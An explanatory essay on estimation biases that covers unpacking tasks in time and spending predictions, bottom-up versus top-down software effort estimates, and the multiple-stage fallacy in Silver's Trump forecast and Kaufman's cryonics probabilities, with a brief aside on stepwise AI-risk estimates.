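Distance in time also seems to weaken the effect. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* (2012), found in five studies that unpacking lengthened estimates less for tasks in the distant future, which people picture more abstractly. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to one of two surveys and found that unpacking a to-do list didn't detectably reduce the planning fallacy.

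Carney and Ülkümen's *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty* (2023) proposes that the effect depends on what kind of uncertainty people see in the task. In their study, 1,150 people read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill, then saw a recipe with either five steps or 15. Both versions of the recipe contained the same information. The longer list raised time estimates only among people who had read that cooking was a game of chance. Carney and Ülkümen suggest that an extra step looks like another opportunity for something to go wrong if the outcome seems random, but like more helpful instructions if it seems to depend on skill. The statistical evidence for this difference was thin (p = 0.04), and the participants did not cook the recipe.

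Roy and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for some unpacking effects. People tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. If they start with a short component and overestimate it, that answer may act as an *anchor*, a starting point that pulls later answers towards it. Their estimate for the whole task then rises even if they haven't remembered any additional work. Anchoring can't fully explain unpacking effects, because the reminders about the jogging clothes named two similar activities and moved the estimates in opposite directions.

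### Longer estimates and more accurate ones

The clearest test of whether unpacking improves predictions looked at spending rather than time. Peetz and colleagues asked people to predict how much they would spend, and later asked how much they had spent. Some listed their expected expenses before predicting, and the rest listed them afterwards. The average amounts, in dollars, were as follows.

| Spending on | Predicted, no list first | Actual | Predicted, list first | Actual |
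|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week (last study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

Listing the expenses almost eliminated the error in people's predictions of their weekly spending, which were otherwise much too low. It made predictions for single events, which were otherwise about right, 31% too high. Predictions for weekends and holidays went from somewhat too low to too high. Listing therefore raised the predictions whether or not they were too low to begin with.

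Even when people predicted their weekly spending well, they often got the individual purchases wrong. In the first study, people expected to buy 3.8 things on average and bought 3.6, but they had foreseen only 1.8 of those purchases. They never bought about half the items they listed, and they bought about as many that weren't on the list, so the errors happened to roughly cancel out.

Estimates can also be accurate in a second sense, which psychologists call *discrimination*. It measures whether people who predict higher figures than others end up with higher figures. Lists had no consistent effect on this. The correlation between predicted and actual spending was lower with a list in three of the five comparisons and higher in the other two. For weekends it fell from 0.80 to 0.19, while for weekly spending in the last study it rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Similarly, in Kruger and Evans's experiments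 on time estimates, unpacking reduced the average error but usually didn't improve discrimination. A method that lengthens both estimates is of little use to a manager who has to decide which of two projects will take longer.

### Hours of work and finishing dates

The stronger the planning fallacy is, the more people need longer estimates. A late project demonstrates the fallacy only if the person also knew that similar projects had taken longer. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the best evidence comes from studies in which people predict how long a project will take, report how long similar ones took them in the past, and later report when they finished.

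People underestimate the duration of long tasks more often than that of short ones. Forsyth and Burt re-examined 35 comparisons of predicted and actual durations from a 2005 review by Roy and two co-authors. About 70% of the predictions were too short. This was true of only 10 of the 18 predictions for tasks that took less than an hour, compared with 11 of the 13 for tasks that took a day or more. This suggests that sums also come out longer because splitting a long task turns it into several short ones, which people are less prone to underestimate.

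It also matters whether people are predicting what Wiese and colleagues call *performance time*, the hours someone spends on a task, or *completion time*, the point at which it is finished. Interruptions, other commitments and procrastination delay the finishing date without adding work. In their fourth study, 125 people predicted both for a real project of their own and later reported finishing it. On average, they expected to spend 17.4 hours on it and spent 17.3, but they expected to finish 3.3 days before their deadline and finished 2.2 days before it.

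Listing a project's tasks can't easily account for interruptions, such as a phone call or a week with flu, because they aren't part of the project. In some studies, asking people for a detailed, concrete plan made their predictions more optimistic. A plan describes how the work will go if nothing interferes, and filling in the details may make people more convinced that it will go that way.

In *backward planning*, the planner starts with the final step and works back to the present, which makes it harder to imagine the task going smoothly, as planners usually do. In each of four studies, Wiese and colleagues randomly assigned people to plan backwards, forwards, or without instructions about direction. In the first study, 232 students planned how to get ready for a date. Backward planners expected to be ready 31 minutes before the date, compared with 43 and 45 minutes in the other groups.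 They also predicted finishing closer to the deadline for an imagined school assignment and for real projects. They didn't expect to spend more hours on the work, so they seem to have allowed for delays outside the task.

Only the fourth study checked the predictions against what happened.

| Planning direction | Predicted days before deadline | Actual days before deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
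| Backward | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Forward | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| No instruction | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Backward planners had by far the smallest gap, which the researchers attribute to more realistic predictions. That explains the difference from forward planners better than the difference from people given no instruction, who made almost the same predictions as backward planners. Their gap was larger mostly because they finished later, which may have been chance, since actual finishing times didn't differ significantly between the groups. The table also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up survey but hadn't finished their projects. Those are probably the worst delays, so the true gaps were likely larger.

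Leaving parts out can also make the sum of the estimates fall short of the actual time, even when it exceeds the estimate for the whole. Roy and colleagues had 381 people listen to a song, fill in a questionnaire and listen to a news report, without telling them they would be asked about time. Afterwards, each person estimated how long each of the three parts had lasted and then how long the entire study had taken. The sum of the three estimates was typically about 19% above the combined length of the parts, while the estimate for the study was about 15% below its actual length. The sum was roughly 11.6 minutes and the estimate for the whole was roughly 10.3. The study actually took about 12.1 minutes, including about two minutes of instructions between the parts that the researchers hadn't asked people to estimate.

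## Bottom-up and top-down estimates in software projects

Software companies estimate much larger jobs than the people in those experiments did, often hundreds or thousands of hours of work. They have also often built something similar before, so they can base an estimate of the whole job on that finished project.

### How teams build the two estimates

A bottom-up estimate starts with a *work breakdown structure*, a list that divides the project into activities. The company in Jørgensen's 2004 comparison used the same nine headings for most of its projects: administration, meetings, analysis, design, programming, database work, testing, documentation, and installation and integration. The estimators can split a heading further, for example into individual screens and reports. They agree on the hours for each item and add them up.

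Some teams estimate only the programming piece by piece and set everything else as a percentage of it. Suppose a system has 20 screens, estimated at 20 hours of programming each, and the team adds 25% of the programming time for design, 30% for testing and 15% for administration. The total is 400 × 1.7 = 680 hours. This is quick, but any error in the programming estimate carries over to the other estimates. If each screen needs 25 hours and the percentages are right, every estimate is 20% too low and the job takes 850 hours.

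To make a top-down estimate, the team compares the new project with similar finished ones and adjusts for the difference in size. If a system with 12 screens took 900 hours, a similar one with 14 might take 1,050. The 900 hours already include the meetings, the rework and the week someone was ill, even if nobody remembers them. Jørgensen, in *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, counts this as the main strength of the method. The method's weakness is that the team needs a similar project and has to know how long it took.

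### Seven teams, two projects

Jørgensen's 2004 experiment tested both methods on real specifications. A large consultancy in Norway supplied seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. The teams estimated two of the company's own projects that they knew nothing about. Project A had just finished after 1,340 hours of work. Project B was a few weeks from completion and eventually took 766 hours. All the teams started with A, which four estimated bottom-up and three top-down, and then used the other method for B. After half an hour of reading, a team had about 90 minutes for a bottom-up estimate or 60 for a top-down one.

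The table gives each team's most likely effort in hours, with the error as a percentage of the actual effort.

| Team | Bottom-up estimate | Error | Top-down estimate | Error | Similar projects recalled, with known effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 (A) | +43% | 1,344 (B) | +75% | No |
| 2 | 1,054 (A) | −21% | 960 (B) | +25% | No |
| 3 | 1,152 (A) | −14% | 860 (B) | +12% | Yes |
| 4 | 1,496 (A) | +12% | 1,600 (B) | +109% | No |
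| 5 | 1,168 (B) | +52% | 2,200 (A) | +64% | No |
| 6 | 760 (B) | −1% | 540 (A) | −60% | No |
| 7 | 1,070 (B) | +40% | 1,500 (A) | +12% | Yes |

On project A, the mean relative error, ignoring direction, was 23% for bottom-up estimates and 45% for top-down ones. On project B, it was 31% and 55%, respectively.

Five of the seven teams did better with bottom-up estimates. This is weak evidence, because at least five would do so about 23% of the time if the method made no difference, and each team used the two methods on different projects. Jørgensen chose not to run significance tests because the teams and projects weren't a random sample from a defined population.

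Teams 3 and 7, the two exceptions, were the only ones that recalled similar projects and knew how much work those had taken. Their top-down estimates were both off by 12%, while those of the other five teams were off by 67% on average. Teams 4 and 6 each recalled one similar project but couldn't remember how much work it had taken, and the company's project database was too hard to search to be useful.

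If recall made no difference, the chance that these two teams would also be the two most accurate would be 1 in 21. Jørgensen noticed the pattern after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a 1 in 21 chance normally would. Still, the explanation is plausible, and team 7 can't simply have been unusually good at estimating, because its bottom-up estimate was 40% too high.

Most of the other teams didn't really make top-down estimates. Teams 2, 4, 5 and 6 had instructions not to divide the project, but they started estimating the programming or comparing parts of the project with earlier work, then settled on a total by intuition. Their errors may come as much from a hurried, incomplete breakdown as from top-down estimation.

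The conditions also favoured the bottom-up method. All the participants had used it before, and most weren't used to working top-down. A company with a searchable archive of past projects might well get a different result.

### Why the estimates came out too high

Estimates from both methods were too high on average. For project A, the mean estimates were 1,406 hours bottom-up and 1,413 top-down, both about 5% too high. For project B, they were 999 hours bottom-up and 1,191 top-down, or 30% and 55% too high. (Jørgensen's text has 1,091 for the last figure, but the four estimates average 1,191.) Forgotten tasks and skewed durations would be expected to make estimates too low.

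Jørgensen attributes the overestimates to the size of the projects, which were both smaller than the company's average. An estimator who is unsure about a project sensibly moves the estimate towards the usual size, which makes estimates for small projects too high. Project B was the smaller of the two and had the larger overestimates, as this explanation predicts. The teams had also just finished estimating a larger project, which may have anchored their estimates.

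The choice of projects probably contributed too. Jørgensen looked for projects with fairly complete specifications, where the finished product closely matched what the customer had ordered. The company's original estimates, also bottom-up, were 1,251 and 824 hours, both within 8% of the actual effort. Nothing had gone badly wrong in either project, so a team that allowed for the usual amount of trouble would have overestimated. Projects like these are a poor test of whether bottom-up estimates are too low when requirements change or serious problems occur.

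Forgotten tasks could even have helped the bottom-up teams. Jørgensen points out that if people tend to overestimate, leaving something out brings the total closer to the actual effort. That might explain part of the result for project B, but not the result for project A, where the two methods gave almost the same average. The bottom-up estimates for A were more accurate because they were less scattered, ranging from 1,054 to 1,920 hours, compared with 540 to 2,200 for the top-down estimates.

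### Where the hours came from

Jørgensen filmed the discussions and classified about 180 pages of transcript by topic. The table shows how the teams divided their talk, measured in words.

| Topic | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the specification | 31% | 49% |
| Looking for similar past projects | 19% | 0% |
| Looking for similar parts of projects | 6% | 1% |
| Estimating programming | 8% | 16% |
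| Estimating analysis and design | 0% | 3% |
| Estimating testing, management and other work | 0% | 4% |
| Estimating or adjusting the total | 27% | 20% |
| Deciding how to estimate | 9% | 7% |

Bottom-up teams spent half their discussion working out what the customer wanted, and this may be a large part of the method's value. When they estimated individual activities, they mostly talked about programming. The 4% of discussion recorded for testing, management and other work understates the attention these received, because Jørgensen counted an activity under "total" if the team estimated it as a percentage of another activity. But a team that gives testing a fixed percentage isn't considering how much testing the particular system needs.

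Jørgensen's *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* uses the same recordings to examine how people arrived at their numbers. In about 80% of the discussions that produced an estimate, nobody explained where the figure came from, and half of those discussions were a sort of bargaining. About 5% used a simple rule, such as six hours for an easy screen, 15 for a medium one and 60 for a difficult one. Another 5% mentioned a similar project.

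The addition in a bottom-up estimate is easy to check, but the numbers being added may be no better justified than a guess at the whole. In Team 6's bottom-up discussion of project B, the project manager suggested 40 hours for eight screens. The developer thought each screen would need a day or perhaps two, so they tried 14 hours per screen, which gave 112, and then agreed on 100. The team's total of 760 hours was six hours below the actual figure and the most accurate of all 14 estimates, but one such success could easily be luck.

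Dividing the project didn't make the teams better at judging their own uncertainty. Each team gave a minimum and maximum effort, and the probability that the actual effort would fall between them. The average probability was 86% for both methods, but only three of the seven ranges from each method contained the actual effort.

Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, found the same problem among advanced programming students who estimated their own working time. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of the students' estimated ranges, where only about 2% should have fallen. Estimating the subtasks separately didn't change this.

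### Experiments that favour top-down estimates

Connolly and Dean ran two experiments. According to Jørgensen's review, splitting the work made estimates more accurate in only one of them. That may be why psychologists disagree about what the study showed.

The review also cites a 1991 experiment by Vicinanza and colleagues, in which the one expert who worked from similar past projects was more accurate than the experts who divided up the work, though that expert may just have been more skilled. It also cites Moløkken's finding that people using a bottom-up method were more over-optimistic, which is the most direct evidence from software that bottom-up estimates are too low.

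*Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold, 2004) describes that experiment in detail. Twenty employees of a Norwegian web development company had about an hour to estimate a real project, an online version of a technical encyclopaedia, from a two-page specification. They could use any method they liked. The company's plan allowed 1,240 hours, but the project took 2,365. All 20 estimates were too low. The median was 937 hours for the ten people who worked bottom-up and 1,260 for the seven who worked top-down. The other three used a mixture or left too little evidence to classify.

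A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.44). It's also hard to separate from the effect of people's jobs, because eight of the ten people in technical roles worked bottom-up, compared with two of the ten in non-technical roles. The technical group's mean estimate was 830 hours, against 1,345 for the non-technical group, a statistically significant difference. Moløkken-Østvold suggests that developers may give low figures partly because speed makes them look competent, while the company judged its designers more on quality. Someone with that motive could produce a low estimate with either method.

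The experiment only weakly supports the claim that bottom-up estimates are lower than top-down ones. Jørgensen's results for project B also suggest that they are lower, but those for project A show no difference.

The psychology experiments on listing tasks generally found the reverse. The two sets of results may be compatible if the result depends on whether the estimator has a good comparison for the whole job, as Jørgensen's top-down results also suggest. None of these software experiments tested that directly, for instance by giving only some teams a record of a similar project.

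### Overruns and forgotten tasks

Outside experiments, software estimates are usually too low. Moløkken-Østvold's review of surveys published from 1984 onwards found that 60% to 80% of projects went over their estimated effort or schedule, and the average project took 30% to 40% more effort than planned. For a 2003 survey, researchers interviewed managers at 18 Norwegian companies about 52 projects. Of these, 76% had used more effort than estimated, and the average overrun was 41%.

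These percentages compare the extra work with the *estimate*, so a 40% overrun is a relative error of only 29%.

The consultancy Standish Group's 1994 *Chaos Report* gives a much higher average of 89%, but this figure is less trustworthy. The group refused to explain how it had chosen its sample, and Moløkken-Østvold suspects that its questionnaire could not record a project that finished below its estimate. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) reports no substantial improvement in accuracy over the years. These figures are all old, though, and may not describe software projects today.

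Many of the estimates behind these overruns were probably bottom-up. In a 1995 survey from New Zealand, 51% of organisations used the method and 13% worked top-down. But the surveys didn't compare overruns between the two, and estimates can be too low for other reasons. Managers sometimes press their staff to reduce a realistic estimate. Customers who choose the cheapest bid also tend to pick a supplier that has underestimated, even if the bidders are right on average. In a study that Jørgensen describes, 35 companies bid for the same project, and the highest bid was almost 30 times the lowest.

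One result from the Norwegian survey fits this explanation. Projects for public clients overran by 67% on average, compared with 21% for private ones, and Moløkken-Østvold reports that many public bodies feel obliged to accept the lowest offer. The surveys therefore show that software estimates tend to be too low, but they can't show that adding up tasks is the reason.

The evidence about forgotten tasks bears more directly on the method itself. Lederer and Prasad asked people at 112 organisations to rate 24 possible causes of inaccurate estimates from 1 to 5. Frequent change requests from users rated highest, at 3.89. Overlooked tasks tied for second with users' poor understanding of their own requirements, at 3.60. Managers who explain their own overruns have a motive to blame the customer. If that affected the ratings, overlooked tasks probably matter more than their score suggests.

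Jones observes in *Estimating Software Costs* that quality assurance, technical writing and integration usually don't appear as phases in a project plan, although together they sometimes take more than 25% of the effort. A plan that left out a quarter of the work would overrun by 33% even if every figure in it were correct.

Jørgensen's teams could hardly forget testing, documentation or integration, because the company's nine headings included them. The employees in Moløkken-Østvold's experiment had no such list, and five of them said their estimates were lower than their colleagues' partly because they had left out activities. This may partly explain why bottom-up estimates did well in Jørgensen's experiment and badly in Moløkken-Østvold's, though the projects also differed. Jørgensen's two projects had gone almost to plan, while the encyclopaedia project took nearly twice the hours its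 own developers had expected.

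## Why a chain of multiplied steps can come out too improbable

A forecaster estimating whether something will happen usually has to multiply the probabilities of its steps, whereas a software team estimating the work in a project adds up its tasks. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician behind the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article on Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists the stages as free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Six factors of 50% multiply to about 1.6%, and Silver's forecast was 2%.

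Trump's nomination doesn't by itself refute the forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. In March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages, Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticized what Silver's figures implied at that point. With two stages left at 50% each, they implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put it at 74%. He accepts, however, that a low probability might have been reasonable in August.

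The comparison is imperfect because the right probability in August for "Trump wins, given that he passes four stages" was an average over all the ways he might pass them, including narrow ones. By March, traders knew how he had passed them. Even if 25% was the right average, a price of 74% or more could occur in as many as a third of such cases. The gap therefore counts against Silver's figures but doesn't prove them wrong.

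Silver later gave up the 50% figures. Fortune (2016) reports that he still gave Trump only a 12 or 13% chance in early January. If Trump had passed two stages by then, the original figures would have given 6%, so Silver had already moved away from them. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses the postmortem Silver published in May. Silver admitted that he hadn't built a real statistical model and thought his starting probability should have been 10 to 12%. Six equal stages give that result if each has a chance of about 70%. Few people would argue much over 50% or 70% for a single stage, but over six stages that choice changes the total from 2% to 12%.

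Yudkowsky blames three errors for results like this: ignoring what earlier successes reveal, giving every step a moderate probability, and overlooking alternative routes.

### Steps that share a cause

The chain rule requires the probability of each step *given that every earlier step has happened*. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the spring of 2016 as he had expected it in August 2015, with a weak candidate struggling to collect delegates. But a candidate who had survived four stages would probably be stronger than Silver had thought.

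Suppose there is a 30% chance that a candidate has broad support. With broad support, the candidate has a 90% chance of winning each of four contests. Without it, the chance is 30% per contest. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of candidate this is should give any single contest a probability of

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

Multiplying 0.48 by itself four times gives about 5%. The correct calculation keeps the two possibilities apart until the end:

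0.3 × 0.9⁴ + 0.7 × 0.3⁴ = 0.197 + 0.006 ≈ 0.20

So the true chance of winning all four is 20%, almost four times the naive answer. The chain rule gives the same 20% if the forecaster updates after each win.

| Contests won so far | Chance that the candidate has broad support | Chance of winning the next contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 56% | 64% |
| 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% |

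After the candidate wins three contests, the forecaster should be nearly sure that the candidate has broad support. The candidate's chance of winning the fourth is then 85%, but the naive calculation still uses 48%.

With six contests instead of four, the example closely resembles Silver's forecast. Each contest has a 48% chance on its own, and multiplying those chances gives 1.2%. The true probability of winning all six is 16%, and a candidate who has won four contests has a 79% chance of winning the last two. The example shows that someone can be right to give every stage about 50% in isolation and still be badly wrong about the whole. Its numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that Trump's real chance was 16%.

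A forecaster who updates in the right direction but by too little also gets a product that is too low. If the forecaster moves only half as far as the table requires at each step, the four probabilities are 48%, 56%, 63% and 67%. These look sensible and rise after each win, but their product is 11%, a little over half the correct figure.

Ignoring the conditions can also make a chain look too *probable*. The chance that the top two cards in a shuffled deck are both kings is 4/52 × 3/51, or 0.45%, while multiplying 4/52 by itself gives 0.59%. The same error occurs with steps that compete for money or time, because success at one leaves less for the next. The bias is downward only if earlier successes make later ones more likely. That seems a fair assumption about an election campaign, but it needs checking in each case.

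### Supposing and seeing

Yudkowsky adds that even people who know the rule find it hard to apply. When they imagine that Trump has won four stages, he says, they change their minds less than they would if they saw him win. He wonders whether this is "some sort of reverse hindsight bias." He cites no evidence for it, but psychologists had already tested something very similar.

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton students about swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Twenty students saw whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one state, then estimated the probability that he had the same result in another. Another 20 only supposed the first result, and a control group of 20 estimated the probability of the second result without any mention of the first. The average estimate was 64% among students who saw the first result, 53% among those who supposed it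 and 51% in the control group. Supposing the first result therefore had almost no effect on estimates of the second. The two results actually matched in 60% of the pairs.

The students who saw real results may have had a further advantage. They did this five times with different states, so by the last round they had seen five results, while the other students had seen none. That could explain some of the gap.

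A six-stage forecast has five conditional steps. If a gap of this size occurred at every one, so that 53% was used instead of 64%, the product would be about 60% lower.

Two further experiments by Zhao and colleagues support Yudkowsky less clearly. They used cards showing an animal and a colour. Students who were asked to suppose that a card showed a dog, for example, estimated the probability of the card's colour less accurately than students who saw the dog. Their estimates were off by 16 percentage points instead of 9 in one experiment, and by 21 instead of 13 in the other, but they weren't lower on average. Errors in both directions partly cancel in a product, so only the election result suggests that chains will come out too low.

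Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, ran a larger test with 450 online participants. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag contained, and judged how likely the computer was to have picked each bag. Those who saw the ball were off by 7.2 percentage points on average, while those who had to say what they would think if the ball were a certain colour were off by 4 points more.

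Imagined balls also moved people's beliefs less. If one bag is 85% blue and the other is 15% blue, a blue ball means there is an 85% chance that it came from the first bag. At the study's average strength of response to such pairs of bags, people would say about 82% after seeing the ball and 76% after imagining it. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 38 academic economists whether thinking through both colours in advance would affect accuracy. Only one expected it to make people less accurate, but overall it did.

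*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) found the same weakness in a voting experiment. Participants had trouble drawing conclusions from hypothetical events, but not from actual ones. Between 50% and 80% of them made poor choices, depending on how much feedback they got.

Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, offer a formal model of why this might happen. In their model, a person follows an event's implications through a network of causes and effects, but takes fewer steps when the event is imagined. In the example of the four contests, the forecaster must first infer from a first win that the candidate probably has broad support, and then infer that broad support makes a win in the fourth contest likely. Someone who stops after the first step will conclude that the candidate probably has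 broad support, but still put the chance of winning the fourth contest at 48%.

### Trusting whoever predicted the steps

The hidden cause that connects the steps may also be a mistake in the forecaster's thinking. AronT (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person's guesses about different stages come from the same few habits of thought. For example, someone who expects institutions to act carefully will give a low probability to every stage that requires carelessness. If one of those stages happens anyway, the forecaster has reason to doubt the habit. But people who imagine that stage happening tend to revise their view of that event and not the habit.

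AronT thinks a second source of correlation is even more important. People often divide a claim into stages because somebody else believes it and they don't. If stages they considered unlikely keep happening, this is evidence that the other person understands the subject better. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday, the trader has learned that the market tends to be right when the two disagree, so the trader should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing. This holds even if the reasons for the four trades are unrelated and the trader has found no flaw in the analysis of Boeing.

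Suppose you give each of five steps a 40% chance, independently of the others, and a rival gives each one 90%. You think there is a 10% chance that the rival's figures are right. If the first four steps all happen, that chance should rise to 74%, and your probability for the fifth step should be 77% instead of 40%. Allowing for the chance that the rival is right raises the probability of the whole chain from 1.0% to 6.8%.

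This argument works only if someone predicted the steps and the two sides disagreed about them. You learn nothing about whose judgement is better from a step that both considered almost certain. In Silver's case, the obvious rival prediction came from the polls. Wang notes in *Did data journalism lose* that Trump was already in first place in July 2015. A forecaster who thought those polls were meaningless should have taken them more seriously each time Trump passed another stage. A list of 30 things that must go right for a technology to work may have no such rival prediction, because nobody has forecast most of them.

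AronT also gives a theorem about *logical inductors*, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple procedure generates a series of statements, and the reasoner supposes that the first ones are all true, its confidence in the next one approaches certainty as the series gets longer, even if it initially considered each statement unlikely. The theorem applies only in the limit, so it doesn't establish how much trust a procedure deserves after four or five correct statements. AronT is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct.

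### Moderate probabilities for every step

According to Yudkowsky, people tend to avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look improbable. The table shows the result of giving every step the same conditional probability.

| Probability of each step | All of six steps | All of twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 85% | 38% | 14% |
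| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Someone who calls a step "very likely" could easily mean either 95% or 85%. Over six steps, that choice determines whether the estimate comes out likely (about 74%) or unlikely (about 38%).

For the market price of 74% to be right, Trump's last two stages needed probabilities of roughly 90% and 80%. Yudkowsky points out that these would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up, especially to people who have read that events given a 90% chance happen less than 90% of the time. He thinks such readers are especially at risk of estimating too low, because they have learned to distrust the high probabilities that a long chain requires.

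Splitting a step makes the problem worse. Suppose a step has a 90% chance, and a forecaster divides it into three equal parts. Each part should get 96.5%. If the forecaster gives each part 90% because that feels right for something likely, the estimate for the whole step falls to 73%. Yudkowsky warns that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages. A comment on *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, a stepwise estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, notes that anyone who has to raise the probability of one step can get the low answer back by dividing that step into several more.

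Yudkowsky cites no study showing that people's probabilities tend towards the middle, and a commenter on his post considered overconfidence the bigger danger. Slovic and colleagues reported overly narrow ranges, which gives the commenter some support. If forecasters give 95% to steps that really happen 85% of the time, the bias is upwards, and a chain of six comes out at 74% when it should be 38%.

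A pull towards the middle also doesn't always lower the product, because it lowers the estimates for likely steps but raises them for unlikely ones. If six steps each have a 30% chance and a cautious forecaster estimates 40% for each, the product is almost six times the correct value. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best to chains of steps that are each close to certain.

The phrasing of the question also matters. Another commenter, under *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, imagined people who never give a probability above 99%. They would give a hundred necessary steps at most a 37% chance of all succeeding. If they also never go below 1%, they would give an outcome with a hundred independent ways of happening at least a 63% chance. Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, gives an example with an alarming conclusion instead of a reassuring one. A person asks whether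 humanity will survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years and answers 99% every time, because that feels reasonable for a year they know nothing about. Those answers imply a 63% chance of extinction.

### Steps that turn out to be unnecessary

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives too low a result if the outcome can happen without some of the steps. The café's first chain had this problem because it left out the second shop.

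Silver's list had an unnecessary step. The sixth stage, the endgame, was a possible fight at the party convention, but as Arbital notes, Trump collected enough delegates beforehand and there was no fight. Yudkowsky didn't think alternative routes were critical to Silver's error, and the calculation supports his view, since removing the sixth stage raises the product from 1.6% to 3.1%, which is still very low.

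Removing the stage goes too far, though, because in August there was a real chance that it would matter. If a step has a probability q of being unnecessary, and a probability p of succeeding when it is needed, the correct factor is

q + (1 − q) × p

Suppose Trump had a 60% chance of avoiding a convention fight once he had passed the fifth stage, and a 50% chance of winning a fight if there was one. The factor for the endgame is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

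Small bypasses add up over a long chain. Five steps that each succeed 60% of the time have a 7.8% chance of all succeeding. If each step also has a 30% chance of being unnecessary, independently of the others, each step's factor rises to 72% and the product to 19%. An estimator could dismiss each bypass as a minor exception and end up with less than half the true probability.

A list of steps can also leave out necessary ones. This makes a multiplied probability too high, because omitting a step is the same as giving it a 100% chance, whereas forgotten tasks make a sum too low. Someone who adds an unnecessary step to a chain and forgets a necessary one may still get an estimate that is about right.

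### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Kaufman's post *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011). Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman listed 31 things that could prevent this, from mistakes in the paperwork to the collapse of society, gave each a probability and multiplied the chances of avoiding them. His answer was 1 in 567. He had decided to sign up if the chance was at least 1 in 33.

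With a list this long, small changes in the chance of getting past each item greatly change the overall chance. Kaufman's figures correspond to an average of about 82% per item. An average of 90% would have given an overall chance of 1 in 26, enough for him to sign up, and 95% would have given 1 in 5.

Yudkowsky called the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" and said it ignored both conditional probabilities and alternative routes. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. He had explained in a footnote to the original post that each one assumed nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. For example, he had estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society hadn't collapsed. He had also given only a 5% chance that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a world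 that had got that far would probably have cheap, powerful computers.

Yudkowsky's charge against Kaufman was mistaken on this point. But Kaufman conceded that it's really hard to imagine a series of surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean, and that people should therefore trust such estimates less. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. By Kaufman's figures, the chance of someone being frozen successfully and staying frozen was only about 3%. If that happened, one explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make most of the later obstacles less likely too. It's doubtful that anyone could work through such implications for 31 items.

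The same dispute has come up over AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied probabilities for five stages to estimate the risk of catastrophe, wrote, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." Harms answered that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you have done it well enough.

Kaufman also defended his treatment of alternative routes. He put the main one, reviving the body itself instead of simulating the brain on a computer, below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. That seems a reasonable answer about the main route, but readers had found smaller ones. His list included the chance that the cryonics company would have no room, and a commenter on *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* pointed out that such companies had taken over each other's patients before. Such transfers also affect a much larger item, the 30% chance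 that the chosen company would go out of business. If another company would rescue the patients half the time, that item should be 15%.

Kaufman himself admitted the clearest flaw. His list had four entries for "other" problems, which together had a 74% chance of preventing revival. Without them, his estimate of the chance of revival would have been about 1 in 147.

Kaufman had shortened the list to 24 questions by *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), in which he and five other people answered them separately. One person ended up with a 65% chance of success, which requires an average of about 98% per question. The others got 20%, 11%, 4%, 2% and, for Kaufman, 1 in 1,500. So people can answer a long list of questions without reaching a tiny probability, though five of the six ended up at 20% or below.

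Kaufman's estimate had fallen even though his list was shorter. The main reason was a neuroscientist's comment about damage to the connections between brain cells, which led him to give a 95% chance that current methods don't preserve enough of the brain. The other five estimates of that chance ranged from 0% to 60%. Replacing his 95% with the 35% that one of the others chose would raise his result from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 115. The list at least made this disagreement easy to find, since nobody could have seen it by comparing six overall guesses about cryonics.

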